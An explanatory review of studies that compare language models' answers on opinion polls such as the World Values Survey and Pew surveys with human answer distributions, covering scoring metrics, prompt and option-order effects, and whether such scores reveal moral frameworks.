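# Opinion surveys of language models and whether they capture moral frameworks

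## Opinion polls, answer distributions and moral frameworks

In opinion surveys of language models, researchers ask a model poll questions and compare its answers with people's, usually grouped by country, political party or another demographic trait. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The questions come from polls such as the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981, or from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Some researchers want to know whose opinions a model's answers are closest to when nobody tells it whom to represent, while others want to know whether it can answer as a particular group would when asked to.

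One such question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. About 31% of both Americans and Russians answered "morally unacceptable". Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put the question to an assistant model made by Anthropic. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, got 0.5%. The request made the model's answers far more conservative than those of actual Russians.

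The share of a group that picks each option is the group's answer distribution, and the probability that a model gives each option is the model's. Each adds up to 100%, so one can lay them side by side. With a longer answer scale the distribution has more shape to it. The World Values Survey asks people to say, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), whether abortion can be justified. In Ukraine in 2020, the World Values Survey (2024) recorded these answers:

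| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 342 | 76 | 93 | 98 | 177 | 107 | 108 | 63 | 35 | 32 |
| Share (%) | 30.2 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The shares exclude 158 of the 1,289 respondents, who did not know or gave no answer. The average answer among the rest is about 4.1, but fewer than one in eleven chose 4. Almost a third chose 1, and there is a second cluster at 5.

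In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four current models on the abortion question and nine other indicators for 40 countries, including Ukraine. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, though with a lag of several years. This is much better than the Russian example would suggest. But to place a country on their map of cultural values, Daryani and her co-authors average the answers to the abortion question. On that item, a model that had every Ukrainian answer 4 would therefore do about as well as one that reproduced the cluster at 1.

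### How a language model yields a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The most direct method reads off those probabilities. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who built the OpinionQA test from Pew polls, print a question with lettered options and look at the point where the answer letter should follow. They keep the probabilities of the letters, ignore every other possible continuation, and rescale. For a question with options A to D, the model's share for A is

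D(A) = e^lp(A) / (e^lp(A) + e^lp(B) + e^lp(C) + e^lp(D)),

where lp(A) is the logarithm of the probability of the letter A. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and spreads the other half over words that are not answers at all. Dividing each by 0.50 yields 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%. If the poll offers a refusal option, Santurkar and colleagues measure it separately.

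Another way to measure a model's distribution of answers is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. If 150 of the 500 answers to a question are "1", the model's distribution has 30% at 1. How widely the answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting chosen by the researcher that controls how often the model produces less likely tokens.

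Researchers can also skip both procedures and ask the model to write down the percentages it expects, which can give quite different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin lands heads and had them simulate a flip. The probabilities of the letters H and T were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a string of 30 flips. So a model may be able to describe a distribution that its own answers do not follow.

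Daryani and colleagues chose written percentages for their study, partly because variation between a model's repeated answers need not represent variation between people. The same caution applies to the letter probabilities. The 30% of respondents in Ukraine who answered "never justifiable" are 342 people, each of whom also has views on religion, the family and much else, whereas a model's 30% is only a figure for one question.

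### Marginal and joint distributions

A marginal distribution is the share of people who give each answer to one question, regardless of how they answered others. A joint distribution is the share who give each combination of answers to several questions.

Suppose half of a group says that abortion can be justified, and half says the same of euthanasia. These two marginal distributions fit both a group in which the same half says this of both practices and a group in which everybody says it of exactly one. Only the joint distribution distinguishes these groups, because it lists the shares for both, for abortion only, for euthanasia only and for neither. Adding up its entries gives the marginals, but the marginals alone are not enough to recover the joint distribution.

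Each poll respondent answers many questions, so polls record how answers to different questions go together. Comparisons with models usually discard this information. Santurkar and colleagues aggregate individual responses into one distribution per question, which they call marginal. A model's letter probabilities are also marginal when they are read one question at a time, and so are 500 samples drawn in separate conversations. To get a joint distribution, a researcher has to link a model's answers to one another. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, does this by asking 143 questions in a single conversation, repeating the conversation many times, and treating each run as one respondent.

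### Positions and moral frameworks

A position is a person's answer to one moral question. A moral framework is the set of principles, values and priorities from which they derive and justify their positions, including positions on new cases. Two Ukrainians who both answer 1 on abortion can have different frameworks. One believes that nobody may ever end a human life, and opposes the death penalty for the same reason. The other accepts what a church teaches about abortion and has no objection to executions. People with the same framework can also take different positions. Two people who both put the prevention of suffering first may answer 2 and 8 because they disagree about when a foetus can feel pain.

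A framework supplies three things that a list of positions does not: coherence across questions, justification, and answers to new cases.

Coherence means that answers depend on one another. Libovický observes that opinions about values tend to come in bundles, so that people who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Survey researchers rely on this when they treat the abortion answer as a sign of something wider. The Inglehart–Welzel map of national cultures, which Daryani and colleagues use, combines that answer with the importance of God and national pride in a scale from traditional to secular-rational values. The political scientist Philip Converse called the degree to which one of a person's opinions predicts the others "constraint", and he doubted that most citizens have much of it. A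 bundle of opinions is also weaker evidence of a moral framework than it looks, because people can adopt a whole set from a party or a congregation without deriving any of them from a principle, and their answers will still correlate.

A justification links a principle to a verdict. Neither a circled number on a questionnaire nor the probability a model assigns to an answer letter includes one. Models readily produce reasons when they answer in sentences. Asked to respond as a Russian, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested answered that traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality confine sex to marriage. A Russian who disapproves of sex outside marriage might well give this explanation, but the answer attributed it to "most Russians", when fewer than a third had called such sex unacceptable. Testing whether a model produces plausible reasons is therefore a poor way to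 test whether it accurately estimates how many people hold a view, and the reverse is also true.

A moral principle also helps answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Someone who rejects abortion because they believe life begins at conception already has most of an answer on discarding embryos after fertility treatment, while someone who has only learned that people like them answer 1 does not. Applying a principle to a new case also takes skills that a poll rarely requires. The undated review *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that Kilov and colleagues (2025) divide moral competence into identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, attaching the right reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. The World Values Survey item names the action in one word, so respondents never have to work out which features of a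 messy situation matter morally.

### Two theories of what lies behind the answers

To describe moral frameworks with survey data, researchers need terms for the values behind the answers. Many take these terms from two psychological theories, each with its own questionnaires.

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, set out his theory of basic human values in 1992. It distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, serve similar motives, while opposite values conflict, so a person who gives great weight to self-direction will tend to give less to conformity. Because the theory concerns the relative priority of values and some people rate everything as important,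 researchers usually correct each person's ratings for that person's average. The theory also predicts how values relate to other opinions. If people who value self-direction tend to approve of abortion, the correlation between approval and the other values should fall step by step around the circle, reach its lowest point on the opposite side, and rise again. Testing this prediction requires data on how answers to different questions correlate, which marginal distributions don't provide.

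Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues, traces moral judgments to a handful of intuitive concerns that people everywhere are predisposed to acquire: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A later version has six foundations because it divides fairness into equality and proportionality. Societies and individuals weight the foundations differently. In American samples, liberals put care and fairness well ahead of the rest, while conservatives weight the foundations more evenly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire first asks how relevant various considerations are when a person decides whether something is right or wrong. It then asks how much the person agrees with certain statements. One statement about sanctity, as reproduced in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one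 is harmed." The theory could distinguish between two people who both answer 1 on abortion, one out of care for the foetus and the other from a sense that life is sacred. It also complicates the idea of justification, because Haidt holds that people mostly reach a verdict by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. If he is right, people also do what a model does when it attaches reasons to a ready-made answer.

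Surveys of language models have used general polls more often than questionnaires based on theories of morality or values. Of the 25 studies in Libovický's overview, nine draw on the World Values Survey, three on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and one on Schwartz's values questionnaire. The theory-based questionnaires are still polls, with fixed options and results averaged over groups. A model could reproduce a country's average score for loyalty even if loyalty had no bearing on its other answers.

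### Matching a population as an aim

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed the term in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and consider the property crucial when a model has to simulate or represent a population's views, for example to test a survey before people take it.

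The proposal turned a way of measuring models into a goal for them, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the question set of Durmus and colleagues, as widely used benchmarks for it. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier called OpinionQA, their own dataset, a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, because an exact match with the American public may not be desirable. Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose the target population, which is awkward for a general-purpose assistant, and that a model that matches its target will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest training on survey data as one promising method, but find it unclear how well the result would generalise to new questions.

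The definition applies "for a given prompt", so if each prompt is a single poll question, a model satisfies it by getting every marginal distribution right, even if its joint distribution is wrong. A stricter test would put a respondent's earlier answers into the prompt and require the right distribution for the next answer among people who had answered that way. The share of people who give answers a and b is the share who give a, multiplied by the share of those people who then give b. A model that passed this test at every step of a questionnaire would therefore reproduce the joint distribution of the whole questionnaire, including the coherence that a poll can detect. The test would not cover the model's reasons or its answers to questions outside the questionnaire.

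## How poll answers become a score for a language model

To test whether a language model agrees more with Democrats or with Republicans, researchers choose a survey, work out how each group answered each question, ask the model the same questions, measure the gap between the model's answer distribution and each group's, and average the result over all the questions. OpinionQA is a good example because Santurkar and colleagues describe each step in detail.

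### From a questionnaire to a group's answers

The questions in OpinionQA come from the American Trends Panel, a group of Americans whom Pew surveys repeatedly. Santurkar and colleagues used 15 of its polls from 2017 to 2021, on subjects from guns to driverless cars. About 2,500 to 10,200 people answered each poll.

Someone who takes a Pew poll sees the questions in order, whereas the model sees each one alone. The researchers therefore rewrote list items to make sense on their own and dropped questions whose wording depends on an earlier answer, including those that repeat the respondent's previous answer and continue, "Is this because...." This was a practical decision, but such follow-ups are about as close as pollsters get to asking people for their reasons, and the remaining 1,498 questions include none of them.

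Next comes the group's answer distribution. People who agree to take polls differ from the population in age, education and much else, so pollsters give each respondent a weight to correct for this. The answer distribution for question q is then

D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q), with Σ w_h = 1,

where F(h, q) marks the option that respondent h chose and w_h is that person's weight. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents are over 65, and 60% of them approve of some policy, against 40% of the younger ones. The raw approval rate is 48%. If people over 65 make up only a fifth of the population, weighting brings it down to 44%.

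OpinionQA has such distributions for the whole sample and for 60 groups, each defined by a single trait such as party, income, religion or marital status. It has a distribution for Democrats and one for widowed people, but none for widowed Democrats.

### From a prompt to the model's answers

One Pew question asks how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence: a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, or not at all. To find a model's default answer, Santurkar and colleagues give it only the question and its lettered options. To steer the model towards a group, they add one of three texts before the question. For Democrats, the text is Pew's question about party affiliation with "Democrat" filled in as the answer, a short self-description in which the speaker says they consider themselves a Democrat, or an instruction to answer as if the model were a Democrat.

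The model's distribution then comes from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, the OpenAI model text-davinci-003, steered towards Democrats, has log probabilities of −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Exponentiating these and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 55%, 45% and almost 0% for the other two.

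The companies' interfaces returned only the most probable tokens (100 from OpenAI, 10 from AI21 Labs), so when an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers assigned it the highest probability it could have had. They also checked how much of the total probability fell on the answer letters. The average was at least 30% for every model, which they consider enough for the rescaled figures to be more than noise. For the models with the lowest totals, though, most of the probability was on text that did not answer the question.

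### Two ways to measure the gap

The answers to most poll questions have an order, and a measure of distance can either use the order or ignore it. The Wasserstein distance uses it. Number the options 1 to N and imagine each distribution as a row of piles of earth. The distance is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. For ordered options there is a short formula:

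W(P, Q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_(N−1) − Q_(N−1)|,

where P_k is the share of the group that chose option k or any option before it, and Q_k is the same for the model.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two distributions option by option. Let p_i and q_i be the shares at option i, and m_i the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i).

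The distance between two answer distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Reordering the options the same way in both doesn't change it.

These measures can differ on which of two wrong predictions is worse. Suppose that, in an invented group answering the gun question, 70% say "a great deal" and 10% choose each of the other options. One prediction has the right shape but is shifted one step along the scale. The other moves 30% of the group to the far end of the scale, splitting the group into two camps.

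| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shifted prediction | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Split prediction | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

To turn the group's answers into the shifted prediction, 60% of them have to move one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.60. For the split prediction, 30% have to move three steps, so the distance is 0.90 and the shifted prediction is better by this measure.

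To compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the shifted prediction, only the first two options matter, because the others don't differ. Since m is 0.4 at both, the formula reduces to 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.565 − 0.200 = 0.365. For the split prediction, m is 0.55 at "a great deal" and 0.25 at "not at all". The four terms are 0.244, −0.132, −0.184 and 0.271, and half their sum is 0.099. The split prediction now scores much better because it puts fewer answers on the wrong option, and the measure ignores how far that option is from the right one.

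The Wasserstein ranking seems more sensible for the gun question. The shifted prediction would lead a pollster to underestimate how strongly people feel, but the split prediction would lead them to believe in a large opposing camp that does not exist. Other questions have answers with no natural order, so there is no meaningful number of steps between them. For example, one question in GlobalOpinionQA, the question set of Durmus and colleagues, asks which of several countries, such as France or Japan, people would trust most to stop the killing of innocent people abroad.

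### The average over questions

Santurkar and colleagues turn the Wasserstein distance into a score called alignment, which they average over a set of questions Q:

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)].

The longest possible move is N − 1 steps, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. They leave refusals out, and place a final option such as "neither" in the middle of the scale. Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and average that. Here is how the invented predictions come out, along with a guess of 25% for every option:

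| | Wasserstein distance | Alignment (OpinionQA) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Similarity (GlobalOpinionQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted prediction | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.365 | 0.40 |
| Split prediction | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.099 | 0.68 |
| 25% for each option | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.61 |

Here, a guess that contains no information about the group still gets a seemingly respectable alignment of 0.70. The score would fall to 0 only if everyone in the group chose one end of the scale and the prediction put all its probability on the other.

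An average score of 0.80 may mean 0.80 on every question, or a perfect match on half of them and 0.60 on the rest. It also doesn't show whether the errors all lean the same way. And because the score compares marginal distributions, one question at a time, it doesn't measure how answers go together. For example, a poll's data file might have one row per Democrat and one column per question. If the respondents carry equal weight, shuffling the answers within each column changes neither the answer distributions nor any score calculated from them. But each row now mixes answers from different people, so a respondent who wants abortion banned without exception may also belong to no religion, support every liberal cause on the list and think that the country has become too permissive.

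### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Some were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. Others were trained further on human demonstrations or feedback.

Their representativeness score is the alignment between a model's default answers and those of the American public or of one group. None of the models did well by human standards. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was, and most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The models with further training were often worse than the base models, although the point of that training was to bring them closer to what people want. The scores by political ideology show the pattern for four OpenAI models, of which ada and davinci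 are base models:

| | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The result that drew most attention is that the base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while the OpenAI models with further training moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues note that these latter groups resemble the published demographics of the workers who supplied OpenAI's feedback, but they do not claim a cause. People over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services had low scores with all the models.

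But the differences between columns are larger than those within them. Ada's lowest score in the table, with the very liberal, is higher than text-davinci-003's highest, with liberals. A more likely reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, not that ada, a very small model, had learned more about American opinion. On a yes-or-no question that divides a group 60 to 40, a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer has an alignment of 0.60, while one that splits its probability evenly because it has no information about the group gets 0.90.

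To test whether text-davinci-003's answers misrepresented people's opinions or only understated their disagreement, the researchers adjusted the human survey results so that nearly everyone in a group gave the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the adjusted results for liberals and moderates. They reflected some of what liberals tend to think but not the disagreement among them. For example, the model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

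Steerability is a model's alignment with a group when the prompt asks it to answer as that group. Santurkar and colleagues measured it for 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide them. Most models moved closer to the group they were asked to represent, but the gains were modest and roughly equal across groups, so the groups a model had matched poorly still lagged behind. After steering, text-davinci-003 still scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives. These figures are somewhat high because, for each question, the researchers kept whichever of three steering texts came closest to the real answers, a choice that can't be made without poll results.

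The third score, consistency, is calculated for one trait at a time, such as political ideology. The researchers first find the ideological group that a model matches best when all topics count equally. They then calculate the share of topics, such as guns, immigration or religion, on which that same group is the best match. A model that is closest to liberals overall and on 12 of 20 topics would score 0.60 for ideology. The published figure is an average over the demographic traits, and it ranged from 0.388 to 0.622 across the nine models. As an example of inconsistency, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion although they leaned liberal elsewhere.

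The score measures whether a model sides with the same group from topic to topic, not whether its views fit together. A model could match liberals best on every topic, and score 1, even if its answers within each topic were unrelated. Shuffling the columns of the data file would also leave this score unchanged. A person with strict principles could score poorly. For example, someone who opposes abortion and the death penalty for the same reason will be closest to conservatives on the first topic and to liberals on the second. Santurkar and colleagues themselves note that individuals can hold beliefs that look inconsistent.

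The consistency score also has a statistical problem, because a group counts as the best match however narrow its lead. The leads are often narrow. For example, davinci's average alignment with four of the five ideological groups lies between 0.768 and 0.774. On a topic such as immigration, which has 19 questions, a few answers could decide which group comes first. The model ada had the highest consistency score, which is hard to read as evidence of a settled outlook.

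### What GlobalOpinionQA found

Three months after OpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries. They collected 2,556 questions (2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey) and posed them to a single Anthropic assistant model. A country's score covers only the questions its people answered, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

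They asked the questions in three ways. In the default condition, the model saw the pollsters' original wording. In the cross-national condition, the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would answer, using six countries including Russia, China and Turkey. In the linguistic condition, the model saw the question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The model had translated the questions itself, and native speakers rated a sample of 100 translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on average.

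By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This similarity is only relative, and even the closest country's answers may still differ greatly from the model's. For example, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

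When the prompt named a country, the model's answers became, on average, most similar to that country's. On individual questions the change could overshoot, as it did with the Russian answers on sex outside marriage, or go in the wrong direction. For example, by default the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market even if some are rich and some poor. When asked how a Turk would answer, it switched to "mostly disagree" and cited worries about inequality that it attributed to Turkish citizens, although a majority of the Turks in the survey had agreed with the statement.

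Changing the language had much less effect on the ranking. Questions in Russian still produced answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The two methods could produce contradictory answers. When an English prompt asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said that the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, which 57% of Turkish respondents also said. Asked the same question in Turkish with no country named, the model defended such calls as free speech.

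The model seems to have treated the name of a country as a request to describe people there, and the language of the prompt only as the language to reply in. Durmus and colleagues suspect that a model with little training data on a country learns superficial associations between that country and certain values. They were also surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This seems to conflict with OpinionQA's findings, though Durmus and colleagues tested only one company's model and used a different measure.

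Both teams found that their main conclusions still held when they shuffled the answer options, but the way a researcher asks can matter much more in other set-ups.

### How well newer models do

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and 18 other datasets into one test and ran 45 models on it. Besides opinion polls, the datasets include moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality questionnaires. For base models, *SimBench* used the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. Models trained to follow instructions wrote out estimated percentages instead.

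The score deals with the problem that an uninformed guess can look good. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores the order of options. For one question,

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q the prediction and U an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100 and the equal guess 0. In the gun example the split prediction would get 33 and the shifted one −33. In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average of TVD(P, U) over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly spread.

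The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning it removed about two fifths of the error that an equal guess would make. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 reached about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the equal guess. Larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason for longer did not help. The scores closely tracked the models' results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). The best match was still partial by October 2025, though stronger models have come out since and 40.8 is probably no longer the highest score.

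Hu and colleagues found an effect similar to the one seen in text-davinci-003. Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where most people agree but made them worse where people are divided, as they tend to be on contested moral questions. The models had particular trouble with religious and ideological groups, the groups one would most expect to share a moral framework.

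Errors can also be large and one-sided on topics with plenty of coverage. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared daily answers from nine model configurations during the 2024 American presidential campaign with polls from five major organisations. All nine overestimated how favourably people saw Kamala Harris, by 10 to 40%. The errors for Donald Trump were between 5 and 10%.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) examined American politics in more detail in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, such as very conservative white women. This gave them 1,680 distributions to predict, one for each question and group. They used one model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, and tried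 two methods. The first was to have the model answer 20 times as a random member of the group, with a one-sentence justification each time. The second was to have it estimate the percentages for the whole group in a single reply.

The written percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 77% of cases. The simulated individuals were far too alike, and often all 20 gave the same answer. This uniformity helped only when the real group was also nearly unanimous.

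For the written percentages, Gong and colleagues report an average Wasserstein error of 0.09. This can't be on the same scale as OpinionQA's distances, so it doesn't mean an alignment of 0.91 or show that models have improved enormously since OpinionQA. The average answers of model and group differed by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a Wasserstein distance normalised as in OpinionQA is never smaller than the difference between the averages. On that scale the alignment would be 0.85 at most, and the questions and groups were also different. The survey data had been public for about seven months when the model's training data ended, so the training data may have included some of the results.

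The model estimated the average opinion of moderates best and that of conservatives worst, while race and gender made no significant difference to the overall error. The Wasserstein error changed by only 0.003 when the model had to give a one-sentence justification before the percentages. Gong and colleagues could account for about half of the variation in the error on held-back questions using only the question's wording and the group, so a pollster might learn in advance which questions and groups need human interviewers. The errors of the simulated individuals were not predictable in this way.

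A list of percentages is of limited use for studying moral frameworks because it has no individual respondents whose answers can be linked across questions. A simulated individual can answer a second question and explain an answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, although simulating individuals scored worse than predicting the percentages.

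## How much of the score comes from the way the question is asked

Gong and colleagues got one picture of American opinion by having a model answer as 20 individuals, and a different one by having the same model write out percentages. Part of any score must therefore come from the procedure. Researchers estimate how large that part is by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options, and measuring how far the answer distribution moves.

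### The pull of the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested OpinionQA's method of reading off the probabilities of the answer letters. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey, and compared the results with the records of about 3.2 million people. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included base models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 3, and post-trained models up to GPT-4. The final version of the paper dates from 2024, so it covers none of today's models.

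Census questions are useful here because some of them divide people evenly and others hardly divide them at all. About half of Americans are male, whereas almost everyone answers no to a question about having given birth in the past year. The researchers measured this spread with normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ p_i log₂ p_i) / log₂ k,

where p_i is the share of option i and k is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options have equal shares. For people, the entropy differed greatly between the two questions. For any one base model it was much the same for both, and it depended mainly on the size of the model.

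The researchers then reordered the options so that each answer appeared once behind each letter. A model that responded only to the content would choose every letter equally often. All the models deviated substantially from this, and those with up to a few billion parameters tended to give the same letter regardless of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favor A because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced B with I, which begins even more sentences, the small models switched to I. Using letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, reduced the preference somewhat, but the models then became more sensitive to an answer's position in the list.

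Pollsters randomise the order to correct for order effects, and averaging a model's answers over many orders does the same. After this correction, base models of every size gave almost equal shares to all options on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but they too remained closer to an equal split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This comparison is demanding because a model can fail it and still predict people's answers better than an equal split would. For example, if people divide 90 to 10 and a model divides 65 to 35, the model is closer to an equal split than to the people.

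A model's preference for an answer letter can look like political sympathy. Suppose, as an invented example, that 55% of moderates, 80% of conservatives and 15% of liberals answer "yes" to a two-option question. A model with no information about the subject puts 70% of its probability on whichever answer is labeled A. For two options, OpinionQA's alignment score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's share of "yes" and the group's. The model therefore aligns best with conservatives (0.90) when "yes" is A and with liberals (0.85) when "yes" is B.

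| | Model's share of "yes" | Moderates | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is option A | 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| "Yes" is option B | 30% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average of both orders | 50% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The model looks conservative when the answer options are in the first order and liberal when they are in the second, because it prefers option A. Averaging the two results removes this preference and leaves an even split, since nothing else guided the model's answers. The model then seems closest to moderates, whose answers have an entropy of 0.99, compared with 0.72 for conservatives and 0.61 for liberals. It would seem closest to moderates on any subject where they were the most evenly divided group.

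Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared to represent a group better when its answers were spread more evenly across the options. This held in the census data and in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In the OpinionQA polls, the base models best matched moderates and people with low incomes, who have the most even answers of any ideological or income group. All the models poorly matched people over 65 and widowed people, who have the least even answers of any age group or marital status. The evenness of the answers can therefore explain the ranking without assuming that the training data contained more text by moderates.

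This explains the base models' results better than those of the post-trained ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their full analysis of the opinion polls because of the cost. They suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after further training could also be an artefact of the letters labelling the answers. But OpinionQA's main conclusions had held when the options were shuffled, and text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer rather than spreading it evenly across the options.

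The researchers also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, with a summary of the earlier answers in each new prompt, so that each run produced one simulated respondent. A simple classifier could tell these respondents from real ones more than 90% of the time, and at least 99% of the time with a 2016 election survey. The classifier saw each respondent's full set of answers, so it could have detected unrealistic combinations, but wrong marginal distributions alone may have been enough to identify the simulated respondents.

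### Playing a respondent or estimating percentages

The near-even answers depend on the procedure too. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their post-trained counterparts 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew poll. In emulation, a model answers 100 times in its own words as a participant, without seeing any options, and another language model sorts the replies into the poll's four categories. In estimation, the model gives the percentages for the whole group. The models did both tasks for the American public and six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and very conservative people.

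The average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, in steps along the four-point scale, were as follows:

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

A guess of 25% for every option has a distance of 0.582, or an alignment of 0.81 in OpinionQA's terms. Each base model was better than its post-trained counterpart at emulation, which meant playing respondents, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimation. Two of the three post-trained models did worse at emulation than the equal guess because their 100 replies were too alike. These replies resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' did, measured by shared two-word phrases. Claude Opus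 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the smallest distance at 0.267, or an alignment of 0.91.

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of the base version of Qwen3 14B matched the poll hardly better than an equal split across the options, but that its free answers came noticeably closer. The model had evidently learned something about American opinion that its letter probabilities did not show. The gain is less impressive by total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the answer options are. By that measure, the base models' free answers beat the equal split in 11 of 21 comparisons, against 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance.

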